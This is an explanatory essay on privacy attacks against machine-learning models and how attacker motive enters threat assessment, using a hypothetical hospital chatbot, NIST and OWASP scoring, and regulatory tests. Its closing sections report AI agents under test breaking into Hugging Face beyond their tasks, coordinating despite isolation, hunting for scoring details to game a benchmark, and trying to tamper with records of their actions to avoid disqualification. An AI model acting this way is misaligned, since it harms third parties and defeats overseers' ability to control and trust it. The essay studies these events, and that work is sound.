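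The white-box attack did even better on the census data, where the attacker had to find Asian people, about 6% of the records. When the attacker had 500 records, 82 of the 100 people the attack chose were Asian, compared with 25 for imputation alone. This gap probably exaggerates the value of the model, because imputation found 55 when the attacker had only 50 records. Something evidently went wrong with imputation at 500 records, and a better method might have come closer to the white-box attack.

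The white-box attack also labeled about 76 patients as Hispanic with high confidence when imputation suggested they weren't, and about 39 of them were. The researchers removed those 39 from the training data and retrained the model, but the attack still identified about 23 of them. Withholding their own records would not have protected most of these patients, because the attack could use what the model had learned from people like them.

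### Does it matter where a guess comes from?

Some researchers regard inference from general patterns as ordinary science. A study showing that a gene affects warfarin doses reveals something about everyone who takes the drug, and few people would want to ban such research. If anyone could make the same guess from public statistics, the model does not add to the risk.

Jayaraman and Evans reply that a person harmed by an accurate guess has no reason to care whether it came from their own record or from other people's. The general patterns also may not be public yet. A hospital might be the only organisation with enough data to know which combinations of age, job and prescriptions suggest a particular disease, and publishing its model would make that knowledge public.

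Both views seem right, but they apply to different decisions. A patient deciding whether to contribute a record needs to know how much that record adds to the risk, which attribute advantage measures. A hospital deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much better an attacker could guess with the model than without it. A trial that compares the attack only with always guessing the most common value doesn't measure either of these.

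### Fairer models and language models

Developers sometimes retrain a model because it works worse for one group than another. Tian, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such retraining makes attribute inference easier in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025). In one experiment, they trained networks to recognise whether celebrities in photographs were smiling, using data in which one gender was heavily over-represented. They then trained fairer versions and tried to infer each celebrity's gender.

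| What the attacker used | Original model | Fairer model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| Internal representation of the photograph | 83.4% | 82.9% | 87.6% |

The fairer model revealed less than the original, though the difference was tiny for an attacker who could see the internal representation. An attacker with access to both models did much better, because the change in a person's score was a clue to their gender. An attacker could compare the two models by saving a service's answers before an update and repeating the same queries afterwards.

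An attacker who has a celebrity's photograph can usually see the celebrity's gender, so these figures don't show that the models revealed a secret. The finding would matter more for a hidden trait. For example, if a bank retrained a loan model to treat a religious minority more fairly, an applicant whose score changed a lot might belong to that minority.

Language models can leak training data more directly by repeating it. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported that a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reproduced almost all of the first Harry Potter novel. But passages from a famous book may appear many times in the training data, while a private person's message may appear only once.

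Testing whether a particular text was in a language model's training data is harder. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues trained many language models of up to a billion parameters to test unusually strong membership attacks. The attacks worked, but in realistic conditions their AUC stayed below 70%, compared with 50% for random scores.

Neither result concerns politics, religion or sexual orientation. A language model that guesses a stranger's politics from his posts is also doing imputation, because it can do so without training on any data about him.

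### What differential privacy can and can't limit

Differential privacy usually works by adding random noise during training, which limits the effect of any single record. Let S and S′ be two data sets that differ in one record, M the training method, and Y any set of models that it might produce. The method is ε-differentially private if:

Pr[M(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ Y]

In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives stronger protection but generally requires more noise. Yeom and colleagues proved that, in membership inference, the share of members an attacker correctly identifies can exceed the share of non-members she mistakes for members by at most e^ε − 1. When ε is 0.1, that is about 10.5 percentage points. When ε is 1, the formula gives 172 points, which is no limit because the difference can't exceed 100, but a tighter formula, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), gives about 46.

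The same limits apply to attribute advantage, because an attacker can turn attribute inference into membership inference. She takes a person whose trait she already knows and uses the model to guess it. If the guess is right, she concludes that the person was in the data. Yeom and colleagues showed that this membership attack has exactly the same advantage as the original attribute attack.

Differential privacy doesn't guarantee that patterns across the whole population stay hidden. Removing one patient from a warfarin dataset barely changes the link between gene variants and dose, so an attacker can still use that link to guess the patient's variant.

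When Jayaraman and Evans trained their models using differential privacy with ε set to 1, the white-box attack worked about as well as before, and about as well on people outside the training data as on those in it. Differential privacy protected individual records as designed, but it didn't stop the attacker from guessing people's race or ethnicity.

In the warfarin study, when ε was 1, Fredrikson and colleagues could predict VKORC1 only about five points better than by guessing the most common variant. But the noise also damaged the link between the gene and the dose, which a doctor needs from the model. In simulated clinical trials with ε at 5 or below, the risk of death and other bad outcomes rose to as much as 1.26 times the risk under ordinary treatment, in which everyone starts on the same dose. Better training methods or more patients might improve this trade-off, but if a trait has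 to affect the recommended dose, the dose will always reveal something about the trait.

Protection also depends on what counts as one record. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy, with a guarantee that applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google said the model would learn essentially nothing about a fact that appeared in only one sequence, but could still learn a fact that appeared in many. If a hundred people had posted the same rumour about the councillor, the guarantee might give him little protection.

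### Has anyone done this to a real victim?

There doesn't seem to be a publicly confirmed case of an attacker using a trained model in this way to learn a victim's politics, religion or sexual orientation. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the queries can look ordinary and the victim may never find out how the attacker learned the trait. But the attribute inference studies described here used models the researchers had trained themselves, so they don't show that criminals have found the method useful.

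Buying sensitive information can be much easier than inferring it from a model. In 2023 Justin Sherman and colleagues at Duke University reported buying data about US military personnel from commercial brokers for as little as 12 cents a record. The brokers offered sensitive information about named people, including their health, finances and religious practices. Brokers' data may be wrong too, but the buyer doesn't need access to a model or most of the victim's record.

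Stealing the data can expose far more people than attacking a model trained on it. In 2015 hackers published details of about 36 million accounts on Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, and extortionists then emailed some of the users. The extortionists did not have to estimate the probability that a particular person was a member, because the leak included users' email addresses.

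Attribute inference makes more sense when the data is well protected but the model isn't, as when a hospital publishes a model's parameters but keeps its patients' records private. Even then, the attacker must already know a lot about the victim. In the warfarin study, the attacker needed to know the patient's final dose, and someone who knows that, such as a pharmacist or a relative, may have easier ways to learn about the patient's health.

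Governments and large insurers could meet these requirements more easily because they already hold detailed records on millions of people. But they could also impute many traits accurately from those records alone, so the model would often add little. An outsider with few records could gain more, particularly from a model whose parameters are public, but their guess may well be wrong. The snoop in the hospital example would probably learn more by buying the councillor's messages from the thief.

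## How does motive enter a threat assessment?

An attack is worth trying if the attacker expects to gain more from it than it will cost them. In symbols, it pays when:

pV > C + qF

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, C is the cost of trying, q is the chance of getting caught, and F is how much getting caught would hurt the attacker. Motive mostly affects V and F, while the defender's security mostly affects p, C and q. Attackers act on their own estimates of these values, so a thief who wrongly thinks a chatbot is easy to steal from may attack it.

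Some official definitions of intent fit this inequality well. In its Cyber Prep method, MITRE defines an attacker's intent as the outcomes they seek, the consequences they want to avoid, and how strongly they care about both. The outcomes determine V, and the consequences determine F.

### What each motive does to V and F

The table applies the inequality to the four people attacking the hospital's chatbot. All the figures are invented. Where the reward or penalty isn't money, the figure is what the attacker would pay to get it or avoid it.

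| Attacker | p | V | pV | C | q | F | C + qF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-off | 0.5 | $200 | $100 | $30 | 0.9 | $20 | $48 |
| Scout | 0.6 | $500 | $300 | $150 | 0.05 | $2,000 | $250 |
| Thief | 0.05 | $40,000 | $2,000 | $500 | 0.1 | $10,000 | $1,500 |
| Snoop | 0.02 | $5,000 | $100 | $50 | 0.01 | $3,000 | $80 |

All four attacks are worthwhile for the attackers. Suppose the hospital checks its logs more carefully and doubles each attacker's chance of getting caught, up to a maximum of 1. The expected cost of attacking, C + qF, rises to $350 for the scout, $2,500 for the thief and $110 for the snoop, so their attacks are no longer worthwhile. It rises to only $50 for the show-off, so he still attacks. He was already planning to post the screenshot under his usual name, and the worst he expects is that the hospital will close his account.

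The show-off wants publicity, and without it his V is close to zero. Publicity hurts the scout, because the hospital will change the chatbot if it hears about her. The thief wants to threaten publicity without causing it, since the hospital has much less reason to pay once the messages are public. The snoop may want to publicize what she learned about the councillor while hiding how she found out.

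The scout's V depends on a second attack, because her copy of the chatbot is worth only what she expects to make by using it in that attack. If the hospital replaces the model before she comes back, the copy may be worth nothing.

An insider's attack can be worthwhile even if V is tiny. *Digital Privacy Under Attack* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a well-meaning hospital employee who is tempted to look up a celebrity patient's records. The employee already has access, so p is nearly 1 and C is nearly 0, and only the fear of getting caught might stop them. If satisfying their curiosity is worth $20 and losing their job would cost them $50,000, even a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting caught should be enough to deter them. But hospitals have sacked staff for doing this, so some people must assume that nobody checks, or not think about the risk at all.

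Song and colleagues say that the likelihood of a privacy attack is closely related to motivation, which is elusive and hard to quantify. Nobody can fill in the table above accurately for a real attacker. The inequality is more useful for working out which attackers a change would discourage than for predicting whether a particular person will attack.

### Intent, capability and targeting

The best-known official method is NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which covers computer systems in general. NIST hasn't replaced it. Assessors using it estimate how likely someone is to start an attack and how likely the attack is to do harm once started, then combine the two. For deliberate attacks, they typically consider the attacker's capability, intent and targeting. NIST provides a scale from 0 to 10 for rating each.

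An attacker scores 0 on the intent scale if they want to disrupt or deface a system and don't care who notices, and 5 if they want specific sensitive information and try to avoid detection. They score 8 if they try to undermine an organisation's critical work, or to get into a position to do so later, while taking great care to stay hidden. The show-off would score about 0, the thief and the snoop about 5, and the scout 5 or 8, depending on what she is preparing.

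The scale is good at connecting an attacker's purpose with how secretive they are likely to be, but it doesn't measure how much they want to attack. The show-off scores 0 but may be the first to attack, so an assessor would be wrong to treat a low score as a low probability of attack.

The targeting scale runs from attackers with no particular target to those who study one organisation and pursue it persistently, perhaps through its key employees or suppliers. It doesn't mention patients or customers, so it fits the snoop poorly. She is as persistent as any of these attackers, but her target is a patient. NIST does, however, count harm to individuals when assessing an attack's impact.

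NIST doesn't give a formula for combining the three scores, so two assessors could agree on every score and still disagree about the likelihood. It argues for considering intent and targeting because they help an organisation narrow down the list of attacks to worry about.

### Motive as one factor in eight

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, provides a formula in its Risk Rating Methodology. Assessors score eight factors from 0 to 9 and take the average as the likelihood of an attack. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. One of the eight factors is motive, which scores 1 for little or no reward, 4 for a possible reward, and 9 for a high reward.

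Assessors then average four scores for the harm to the business. The table gives one plausible set of scores for the hospital. A higher score always means more risk, so an attack the hospital is likely to detect gets a low score for detection.

| Factor | Show-off | Scout | Thief | Snoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's skill | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Motive | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Opportunity | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
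| Size of the group | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Ease of finding the weakness | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of using it | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| How well known it is | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Detection | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Likelihood** | **5.625** | **5.0** | **5.5** | **3.625** |
| Financial damage | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Breach of rules | 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Privacy violation | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
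| **Impact** | **2.0** | **1.0** | **7.5** | **2.5** |
| **Overall severity** | **Low** | **Low** | **High** | **Low** |

The show-off scores 1 for skill because he can copy a jailbreak that someone else posted. The scout and the snoop both score 4 for opportunity, the scout because she needs the means to train a copy and the snoop because she needs the councillor's message. The snoop scores only 2 for group size because hardly anyone else has that message.

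All four likelihoods are medium. OWASP has assessors look up the severity in a grid, where the thief's medium likelihood and high impact give "High". Multiplying likelihood by impact also separates the other three. The thief scores 41.3, the show-off 11.3, the snoop 9.1 and the scout 5.0. The thief comes first because he would do the most damage to the hospital, and his motive has little effect on his rank.

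The scout's place at the bottom is misleading, since her impact is low only because she hasn't used the copy yet. If she is preparing to steal patients' messages, the hospital should give her the thief's impact score of 7.5, which makes her severity high too.

The snoop's low severity is also misleading because the four impact scores measure harm to the hospital. Exposure could end the councillor's career, yet a privacy violation affecting one person scores only 3. OWASP encourages organisations to add their own factors, and suggests that a military application might add loss of life. If the hospital added harm to the victim and scored it 9, the snoop's impact would rise from 2.5 to 3.8 and her severity from low to medium.

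### Why motive hardly changes the score

The likelihood score is an average of eight factors, so raising motive from 1 to 9 adds only one point. If the hospital decided the thief had almost nothing to gain, his score would fall from 5.5 to 4.5, and his rating would still be medium.

The extra point changes the rating only when the likelihood is near a boundary. The show-off's likelihood is 5.25 (medium) if his motive scores 1 and 6.25 (high) if it scores 9, so his overall severity would depend on the assessor's estimate of how much he enjoys attention. The snoop's likelihood is near the lower boundary and would fall from medium to low if her motive scored 1.

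An average also overstates the threat when motive is weak. Suppose a system scored 9 on the other seven factors, meaning anyone could break into it unnoticed, but scored 1 on motive because attackers had nothing to gain. The average would be 8.0, which is high. The inequality multiplies V by p, so if V is zero the attack is never worthwhile, however easy it is.

OWASP lets organisations give some factors more weight than others. If motive counted three times, the thief's likelihood would be:

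(35 + 3 × 9) / 10 = 6.2

The 35 is the total of his other seven scores. His likelihood is now high, and his overall severity rises to "Critical". The others would stay in the medium band, with the show-off on 5.3, the scout on 4.8 and the snoop on 4.7. This ranking seems more sensible, but the choice of three is arbitrary. OWASP suggests adjusting the numbers until the results match the ratings of a team of experts, which helps only if the experts are right about attackers' motives.

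OWASP's page on the method now warns that people have argued for years about how to weight attackers' skill, and it lists more established methods, including NIST's. OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks* (2017) explains that its ranking of common web application risks left out the likelihood of the attacker, because each organisation has to judge that for itself.

### Assuming that somebody is motivated

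Data-protection regulators mostly avoid estimating motive. In Britain, an organisation that wants to release anonymised data has to apply the "motivated intruder" test. It assumes that somebody wants to identify the people in the data and considers whether they would succeed. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, sets out the test in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*

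The intruder is reasonably competent, can use resources such as the internet and public records, and is willing to question people who know the victim. The ICO's examples of possible intruders include journalists, estranged partners, stalkers, industrial spies and researchers who want to show that the anonymisation is weak. The ICO lists curiosity, mischief, money and political campaigning among their motives.

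The test fixes V in the inequality at a fairly high level and concentrates on p. Motive still matters in deciding how capable an intruder to assume. The ICO says that someone who values the data highly may use specialist equipment or commit crimes to get it, so an organisation with confidential files should consider more capable intruders.

Motives can also change over time. In an example from the ICO, a researcher asks a public authority every year for statistics about the people in one of its programmes, including their religious beliefs and nationality. The authority releases the statistics for three years but refuses in the fourth, because by then the programme has fewer participants, more information about it is public, and a high-profile event has made it more likely that someone will want to identify the participants.

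The test suits the snoop well because the ICO tells organisations to consider whether the intruder knows the victim, has one person in mind, and knows that this person is in the data. A hospital that used the test would probably think of someone like her, but one that scored its risks by the damage to itself might not.

The ICO doesn't treat the possibility of an educated guess as a data-protection risk, even if the guess turns out to be right. This makes the test workable, because someone can make a guess about almost anybody. But the councillor could still be harmed if newspapers published a guess.

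The test goes back to a 2012 code of practice, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The ICO published the current guidance in March 2025 and has since put it under review because of a new data law. The guidance lists AI chatbots among an intruder's sources of information, along with libraries and church records.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) uses a related test to decide whether the chance of getting personal data out of an AI model is small enough for the model to count as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the board tells regulators to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation responsible or by anyone else (EDPB, 2024). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, regulators should judge this on objective factors, including the context in which the organisation releases the model.

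The phrase comes from the preamble to the GDPR, which mentions the cost of identification, the time it would take and the technology available. It doesn't mention motive, but it's hard to judge what means someone is likely to use without considering why they would bother. Suppose it would cost $50,000 to extract one patient's messages from the hospital's chatbot. A curious neighbour wouldn't pay that, but a foreign intelligence service might if the patient were a minister.

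### Ranking attackers by their resources

People who protect the most advanced models tend to start from what attackers can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, divides attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", from opportunistic criminals who want money to well-funded state operations. It also describes five levels of security for a model's parameters. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary that the report covers 38 ways to attack and estimates how feasible each would be for each category of attacker.

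Motive partly defines the weaker attackers, since an opportunist who wants money will usually go after the easiest target. The highest category covers the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions, so a state's rank also depends partly on how badly it wants the model.

This approach suits a developer with one extremely valuable file, because plenty of people would want it and the main uncertainty is what they can do. It is less helpful to the hospital, because the show-off, the scout and the snoop could all fall into the lowest category even though they want different things and different defences would stop them.

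Newer guidance on AI has added much more detail about attackers' capabilities than about their motives. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five categories of attacker to the know-how behind AI models, which is harder to protect than a file because someone can pass it on in a conversation. It describes 44 ways to attack and the level of security that would probably stop each category of attacker, but not which category a company should expect.

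Agentic Threat Modeling, a guide to scoring the risks of AI agents, rates an attack as "unlikely" if it needs several failures in the defences at once and a sophisticated attacker, such as a state or a highly skilled person with inside knowledge. This rating is reasonable for most organisations, since few states are interested in them. But if a state badly wants something that an agent can reach, a difficult attack may be quite likely.

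### Defences for each motive

An organisation that has some idea of its attackers' motives can choose defences that affect the right part of the inequality.

The hospital can offer recognition-seekers credit for reporting a weakness. In the first table, the show-off expects to be $52 better off by posting his jailbreak, because pV is $100 and C + qF is $48. If the hospital promises to thank him publicly and fix the problem quickly, and he values that at more than $52, he will report it instead. Jailbreaking can remain profitable as long as reporting is more attractive. This won't work on someone who just wants to make his friends laugh, because public thanks won't do that.

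Less informative answers, such as a single standard refusal, are a better defence against a scout because they raise C and lower p. Replacing the model occasionally also lowers V, because the scout's copy goes out of date. The drawback of a standard refusal is that a patient whose harmless question is refused won't know how to rephrase it.

Spending limits and regular key replacement work against criminals who resell access, because they reduce what a stolen key is worth. Suppose the hospital rents its language model and its key allows at most $200 of use a day. If the hospital replaces the key every 30 days, a thief who steals it at a random moment has an average of 15 days to use it, or $3,000 of use. At the 97% discount that Google found on underground markets, he could resell that for $90. If the hospital replaced the key every week, he would have an average of 3.5 days and could resell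 the access for about $21.

But a spending limit does not protect patients' messages. A thief might find what he wants with a few dollars' worth of queries, which would not stand out on the hospital's bill.

Collecting less data is the best defence for sensitive attributes. If the hospital had left the sexual health clinic's messages out of the training data, the snoop could not find the councillor's messages by querying the chatbot, and the thief would have less to steal. The chatbot would probably be worse at answering questions about sexual health, so the hospital might write standard answers for it to use.

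Attackers adapt to defences, a response NIST calls "threat shifting". They may wait, choose another target, put more resources into the attack or change their method. Motive gives some idea of which they'll choose. The show-off and the thief can easily move on to another hospital, but the snoop can't, because she is interested in only one man. If the chatbot is secure, she may try bribing a receptionist instead.

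### Defences that work whatever the motive

Some defences, such as query limits and differential privacy, are worth having even if the hospital doesn't know who is attacking it. If the chatbot has no access to patients' records, nobody can trick it into revealing them, whether for money, out of curiosity or to get a screenshot. Fixing known jailbreaks also helps, because anyone can copy them.

Better detection belongs only partly in this group. It helps the hospital respond to any attack but, as the first table suggests, it deters only attackers who mind getting caught.

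A hospital can't afford every defence, so it also has to compare costs and benefits. According to Grosse and colleagues, a company will adopt a defence only if it costs less than the expected loss from the attack. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a thief will steal patients' messages, costing the hospital $2 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so a defence that halves the chance of theft is worth up to $50,000 a year.

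The same rule gives a poor result for the councillor. If the snoop's attack has a 1% chance each year of succeeding and coming to light, and that would cost the hospital $10,000, the expected loss is $100 a year. A hospital that considered only its own losses wouldn't spend $5,000 a year to protect the councillor. If it also faced a $1 million fine for the leak, its expected loss would rise to $10,100 a year, and protecting him would be worth the money.

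## Should defenders plan for likely motives or for the worst case?

A hospital that budgets by expected loss has to guess who will attack and how badly they want to. Many security researchers would rather not depend on such guesses, and think a system should withstand anyone able to attack it, whatever their motive. Others reply that nobody can afford this, and that most attackers take the easiest route anyway. Planning for the worst case is right for losses that can't be undone, but it's expensive for most others.

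### The case for assuming the worst

Defenders rarely know attackers' motives, and a system may stay in use long enough for new ones to appear. Keeping the design secret doesn't help for long, because employees leave, documents leak, and an attacker can learn a lot about a model just by querying it. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything except the key.

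Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and others argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that language-model defences should be tested against the strongest possible attacker, who adapts the attack to the defence and has no artificial limit on computing power. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection this way and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported that hardly any attacks succeeded.

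The same thing had happened to older defences. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on protecting chatbots that look things up in documents, reviews these cases. Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting altered inputs. Another group examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven only obscured the gradients that attackers use. Tramèr and colleagues then broke thirteen more.

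These defences had looked strong because the researchers tested them against attackers who didn't adapt. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains that a test with a fixed attack is informative only if the attack would probably find a damaging input when one exists. Otherwise, the attack may fail simply because it missed that input.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that worst-case tests also help estimate how badly a model could fail in the real world, even if no one attacks it. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial motivation to harm self-driving cars. But dirt on a sign might cause the same error as a deliberate attack, so the lack of a motive isn't a good reason to skip the test.

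### The case for planning by likelihood

Apruzzese and colleagues found that real attackers mostly use methods that take little effort, and they want defenders to weigh the cost of each defence against the likelihood and damage of the attack. The head of AI at Sophos made a similar point. He said his company didn't prioritise adversarial examples because plenty of more common attacks already get past detectors.

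The worst case also has no natural limit, since the strongest attacker imaginable could bribe the hospital's staff or threaten their families. The hospital has to stop planning for stronger attackers at some point, and choosing that point involves a judgement about who is likely to attack.

Strong defences can also hinder honest users. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) criticises researchers for consistently reporting how many attacks a defence stops but not how much legitimate behaviour it blocks. Its example is a defence that stops 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of everything else. On the hospital's chatbot, this defence would block two in five honest questions from patients.

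The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, as long as companies can put more common threats first. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* agrees that a test should depend on its purpose, so a spam detector whose attackers can't see the model needs a very different test from a self-driving car. Testing for the worst case also costs much less than defending against it. The hospital could hire testers to attack its chatbot with full knowledge of how it works, then decide that some of the weaknesses they find aren't worth fixing.

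### Which losses call for worst-case planning?

If a spammer finds a way past an email filter, users complain, the provider adjusts the filter, and the damage is a few days of unwanted email. Because a wrong guess about spammers' methods does so little harm, the provider can concentrate on the tricks they use now.

A developer can't recover leaked weights in the same way. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't take back the ones people already had. The leak did Meta little lasting harm, since the company gave away a better model that July. A leak might do more lasting harm to a developer whose model could help people carry out serious cyberattacks.

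Exposing someone's sexual orientation is just as permanent. Unlike a stolen card number, which a bank can replace, the information can't be taken back once the councillor's colleagues have read it.

Small risks of permanent harm also add up. Suppose the hospital keeps the sexual health clinic's messages for 30 years, and each year there is a 2% chance that somebody wants them and manages to steal them. The chance of at least one theft is:

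1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

A 2% yearly chance that the spam filter works badly for a week would hardly matter, because the filter would recover each time. The 2% figure also depends on a guess about what people will want decades from now. The hospital would do better to spend its time deleting the messages than refining the estimate.

The hospital can plan for jailbreaks that produce embarrassing screenshots according to how likely they are, and plan for the worst case when deciding whether to keep the clinic's messages at all.

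### One theft can serve several motives

An assessment based on one attacker's motive can miss what other people later do with the stolen data. The hackers who breached the dating site Ashley Madison first demanded that its owner close it, saying the company had cheated customers who paid to have their profiles deleted. After the hackers published the data, extortionists used it, and other people built websites where anyone could look up a spouse's email address.

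The hackers presented the theft as a protest, but people they had probably never met used the stolen data to check their suspicions or make money. An assessor who correctly predicted the hackers' motive would have expected the company to be embarrassed, but might have overlooked the blackmail of its customers.

Once stolen data is published, people who want it no longer have to break in. In the inequality pV > C + qF, the chance of getting the data, p, is then close to 1 and the cost, C, is close to zero, so even idle curiosity is enough. If the show-off in the hospital example stole patients' messages for fun and posted them, the thief and the snoop could both use them without attacking the chatbot. The hospital should therefore rate a theft by the worst use anyone could make of the data, even if the person most likely to steal it is a prankster.

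### Cheaper attacks make weak motives sufficient

Attackers with weak motives also become more dangerous when attacks get cheaper. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* notes that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. Attackers can use models for work that once took skilled people, such as searching thousands of stolen messages for something embarrassing.

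Suppose a man would pay $20 to read a colleague's private messages. He has a 50% chance of success, so pV is $10, and his fear of getting caught, qF, is equivalent to a $2 cost. If the attack costs $45, his total cost is $47, which exceeds $10, so he doesn't attempt it. If the cost of the attack falls by a factor of nine, to $5, his total cost is $7 and the attack becomes worthwhile, even though he is no more curious than before.

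If the cost fell by a factor of 900, to five cents, anyone who valued the messages at more than $4.10 would have reason to attack. Almost all of that $4.10 reflects the risk of getting caught, so deterrence is most of what holds people back when attacks are nearly free.

This example exaggerates the effect, because the price of running a model is only part of the cost of an attack. Defenders can use cheap models too, which may lower p. But an organisation that dismissed a group of attackers as too weakly motivated to attack should reassess that group whenever attacks get cheaper.

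### The protester and the bank robber

Whether they plan for likely motives or for the worst case, defenders usually assume the attacker is in the wrong. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, object that a facial recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. If its developer makes it work on masked faces, it will identify both. They note that DARPA, the US military's research agency, called in 2019 for machine learning that can't be deceived, without specifying who might be deceiving it.

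Membership inference could also help someone find out whether a company used their photograph to train a face recogniser, which might help them decide whether to sue. Extracting information from a lender's model may be one of the few ways to check whether it uses race or gender to decide who gets credit. Defences against these attacks protect the people in the data and the company's secrets, but they also make the company harder to scrutinise.

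Albert and colleagues also describe a possible arms race. Protesters cover their faces, and the state gets better at recognizing partly covered faces. The protesters try clothing and then glasses designed to confuse the system, until the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. The researchers admit that this may seem far-fetched, but each step is an ordinary response to an evasion attack, and the protesters end up under more invasive surveillance than before.

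This is a strong argument against helping a repressive government secure its cameras. It is weaker for the hospital, whose patients mostly benefit from better security. Even there, someone checking whether the chatbot gives worse answers to patients with Muslim names could look just like the scout. The hospital could give approved auditors separate access, but it might approve only those it likes.

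Albert and colleagues want companies that sell machine-learning systems to turn away customers with poor human rights records and to refuse to strengthen systems against people such as protesters. This is more practical than asking a system to detect good intentions, because a government's past conduct is often public, unlike a masked person's motive. They acknowledge that voluntary measures have had limited success against spyware abuse. They also suggest that products log attacks, which seems risky because a government could obtain the logs and use them to find the protesters.

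### When the attacker is an AI agent

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software by giving tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though OpenAI hadn't asked them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, and their actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

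METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that couldn't be completed in the intended way, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. METR judged that they attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

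The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. METR had an AI model read what 100 of them wrote around the time they joined the attack, and label every reason it found.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords and keys | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
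| Another agent's instructions, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were mainly interested in the scoring, and about 30 in solutions or other attempts. Before this investigation, people had generally assumed the agents wanted to steal the answers. Platformer, a technology newsletter, acknowledged that it had been wrong about the reason since the attack. The mistake matters for defence because moving the answers somewhere safer wouldn't have stopped agents that were looking for something else.

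Investigators of human attackers almost never have evidence this good. But an agent's written reasoning may not show everything that led to its actions, and METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully. Its analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

The agents were also wrong about the test. They had already worked out answers that would have passed, but hundreds of them broke into a company, largely because they had concluded that the scorer would check how they got those answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI's test included no such check.

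### What does "motive" mean for an agent?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would be silly not to describe the AI agents as having motives and goals. Developers train models to imitate human writing, then reward them for succeeding at difficult tasks. This produces software that makes plans and backup plans and looks for creative ways to reach a goal. Describing an agent as having motives is useful for predicting what it will do, even if it's unclear whether the agent hopes to gain anything or has any feelings about the goal.

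Patel wondered why the agents cared about a test that, unlike training, brought them no reward. Cotra replied that a model that tried hard only during training would be useless to customers, so its developer would keep training it until it tried hard elsewhere too. Patel also suggested that a hacking task might have put the models in a criminal frame of mind. Cotra thought the impossible tasks were a more likely cause, since OpenAI had reported that an agent given an impossible biology task also broke out of its test environment to cheat. Nobody outside OpenAI could test this, because the main model was no longer available.

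In principle, a developer can trace an agent's motive to its training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR's investigation of the July attack didn't cover that question.

### Do profit and punishment still matter?

When criminals use agents as tools, the old reasoning still applies. The people who ran the automated tool that Symantec's decoy caught wanted money and could go to prison. The July attack was different because no person seems to have wanted it.

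Some of the agents' decisions still fit something like the inequality, with a passing score in place of money. One agent considered interfering with its own scoring but dropped the idea because it put the chance that this would help at under 5% and the risk of ruining its result at perhaps more than 20%. However, some agents accepted that they would probably fail their own tasks to get information for the other agents. An assessor who assumed that every attacker was self-interested wouldn't have expected that.

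The agents resembled people even less in how fear of punishment affected them. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says the agents' actions would have been a serious felony if a human had done them. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few had ethical doubts, but METR found that such doubts rarely changed what they did. At least one refused to take part, but none tried to alert a human.

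The agents did try to avoid disqualification. At least a fifth of those METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, because they expected the scorer to read those records. The risk of getting caught led them to look for ways to hide the cheating instead of stopping.

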